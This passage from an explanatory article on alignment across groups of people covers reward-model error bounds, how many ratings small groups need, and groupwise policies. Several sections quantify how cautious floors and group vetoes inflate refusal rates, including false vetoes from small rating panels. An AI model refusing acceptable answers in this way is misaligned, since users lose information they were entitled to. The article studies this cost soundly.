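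The two reward models contain estimation errors. Let ε be the largest error in the protected group's reward. Latham and Moharrami prove that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the group's average falls short of J by at most ε plus a term that shrinks with more steps. A more cautious version aims for J + ε, so that the true average meets the floor with the same probability. If it can't certify such a policy, it stops and reports this. The error ε shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. This guarantee is stronger than the one for max-min training. Latham and Moharrami credit Chakraborty and colleagues with at most an asymptotic guarantee, which holds only as the data grow without limit.

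The guarantee covers an average over prompts, so a policy could give group D a value of 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half and still meet a floor of 0.5. Latham and Moharrami state that the guarantee does not apply to individual prompts or responses, or to a different mix of prompts. It also assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the developer can compute exact averages, which is hard for free-form text.

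Comparisons also can't show whether a group's average is above a fixed floor. If group D valued every response to a prompt 0.3 lower, its choices would be the same but its average would fall by 0.3. Guaranteeing a floor of 0.5 therefore requires other information, such as ratings. The developer could instead promise an improvement over the starting model, which comparisons can support, but this is a weak guarantee if the starting model treats the group badly.

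### What small groups cost in data

If a developer asks n randomly chosen members of a group whether a response is acceptable, the 95% margin of error is at most 1.96 × 0.5/√n. About 100 ratings give a margin of 10 percentage points, and about 1,070 give a margin of 3. To get 1,070 ratings from a group that makes up 5% of the population, the developer would have to recruit about 21,000 people at random. The developer could instead recruit group members directly, but would first have to decide which groups matter.

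Dividing people into smaller groups makes the shortage worse. Wu and Bodhwani point out that an estimate by age, gender and religion may depend on far fewer respondents than one by age and gender. The DIVE study had only about 21 raters for each combination of age, gender and ethnicity. Even if everyone in one of these groups rated the same image, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points.

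A developer who makes promises to many groups has more chances to be wrong. If 30 independent estimates each have a 5% chance of missing the true value, the chance that at least one misses is about 79%. Keeping that total error probability at 5% requires about 2,750 ratings per group for a 3-point margin, instead of the 1,070 needed for a single group. The size of the smallest group matters much more than the number of groups.

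Guaranteeing that failures are rare takes even more data. If a developer tests n randomly chosen prompts and finds no violations, they can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 3/n. Certifying a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests with no violations. If each test needs 100 ratings from a group to decide whether the response was acceptable, the developer needs about 300,000 ratings per group.

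Too little data about one group can mean more refusals for everyone. Suppose the developer wants a true average of at least 0.5 for group D but has only 100 ratings, so the estimate could be wrong by about 0.1. Aiming for 0.6 to be safe raises the share of refusals from 44% to 56% and lowers the overall average from 0.642 to 0.608. With 1,070 ratings, the developer could aim for 0.53, and 48% of answers would be refusals.

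### How vetoes become refusals

Unlike floors on averages, veto rules can exclude individual responses, but they also reduce the number of prompts the model can answer. Suppose each group rejects every helpful answer to 10% of prompts. If the groups reject answers to the same prompts, the model refuses 10% of the time however many groups there are. If their objections are independent, it refuses 41% of the time with five groups and 65% with ten. A developer therefore needs to measure how much the groups' objections overlap before giving each group a veto.

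Small panels can produce vetoes that the full groups wouldn't support. Suppose 30% of each group's members reject an answer, and a group vetoes it when most of its panel reject it. If all members voted, no group would veto the answer. The table shows the results for random panels from 30 groups.

| Raters in each panel | Chance that a given panel vetoes | Chance that at least one of 30 vetoes |
|---|---|---|
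| 5 | 16% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 40% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.1% |

With five raters per group, the model would almost always withhold an answer that 70% of every group accept. Ignoring groups with small panels would remove these false vetoes, but it would also leave the groups that are hardest to recruit unprotected. The developer has to pay for larger panels or accept one of these errors.

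### Measured trade-offs

Experiments have found smaller conflicts than the worst-case theory allows. Latham and Moharrami tested their method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate labels for the safer and the more helpful of two responses. They maximised safety while requiring the policy to close at least 70% of the helpfulness gap between the starting policy and the most helpful choice. On about 74,000 training comparisons, the average safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60 and the helpfulness score from −0.89 to −0.65. On about 7,000 test comparisons, the safety score was −1.60 and the helpfulness score was −0.63, which met the helpfulness requirement.

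Both scores improved, so on these data a developer could ask for more helpfulness without making the model less safe. The test does not show that the answers were actually safer, because the same learned reward models trained the policy and graded it. The policy also only chose between two existing responses to each prompt. The two criteria came from separate questions about safety and helpfulness, so the experiment did not test a floor for a group of people. It also did not count refusals.

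Keeping disagreement in the reward model can also improve safety. When Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by a low percentile of their predicted scores, harmful responses came first less often, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only slightly. The loss was larger in the film experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people liked the proportional policy's choices much less than those of Nash learning. The losses differ because a low percentile lets objectors push a response down, while a proportional policy has to give every group its favourite some of the time.

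### One limit for everyone, or several

Most of these conflicts arise because everyone shares one policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the policy depend on the groups a user belongs to. An assistant with user accounts already has some information about group membership, for example from settings or saved instructions. The paper's method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, maintains a separate lottery for each group. In each training round, it combines the lotteries for one user's groups, collects one comparison from that user, and updates those lotteries.

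Groups can overlap, which makes separate training impractical. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations of membership, most of which would have very few users. Brodkey and colleagues prove that their single policy gives every group at least the same share of its own best average as Nash learning guarantees the whole population. That share approaches 100% for groups whose members agree on a favourite response, if the limit on drift allows the policy to give it. Otherwise the guaranteed share can't be improved in the worst case, because group membership may be unrelated to what people want.

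The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. Under the proven bounds, with three responses and three groups, keeping the error in group D's preference margin below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 620,000 comparisons on one prompt. The constants in such proofs are usually loose, so far fewer comparisons may be enough in practice.

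Brodkey and colleagues ran an experiment with human ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per respondent for training and held-out ratings to measure the results. The worst-treated group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so it received about 93% of its best possible average instead of 78%. The researchers also ran an experiment with ratings that a language model generated for six answers to one question. In both experiments, distortion fell in every group they evaluated.

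In the fireworks example, giving each group its favourite response (F to group A, C to group B and R to group D) would raise the average value from 0.778 to 1. But that average counts only how each user values their own response and ignores the risk to bystanders, even though 51% of users would now get the ignition figures.

This is the main argument for a strict common limit where an answer could harm other people. A common limit is also easier to test, because the developer can pool all users' conversations and check them against one standard. The case for variation is stronger when the user bears the risk. One adult may want blunt medical information that another would find distressing, and a school may want tighter limits than a company that employs licensed pyrotechnicians. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing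 views, and cite calls to bound it.

A limit shared by all groups can still affect them unequally. For example, a model with a strict rule about weapons would refuse hunters' ordinary questions far more often than most people's. The developer can check for this by comparing how often the model refuses acceptable questions from different groups. If refusal rates are near 10%, measuring the difference between two groups to within 3 percentage points takes about 770 such questions from each.

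The developer can combine the two approaches by excluding F for everyone and letting the choice between C and R depend on the group. Groups A and B then receive the cautious answer, group D receives the refusal, and nobody gets the ignition figures. The average value is 0.949, which is 0.051 lower than under full variation, and group A bears the whole loss. Group D still objects that 81% of users receive general guidance.
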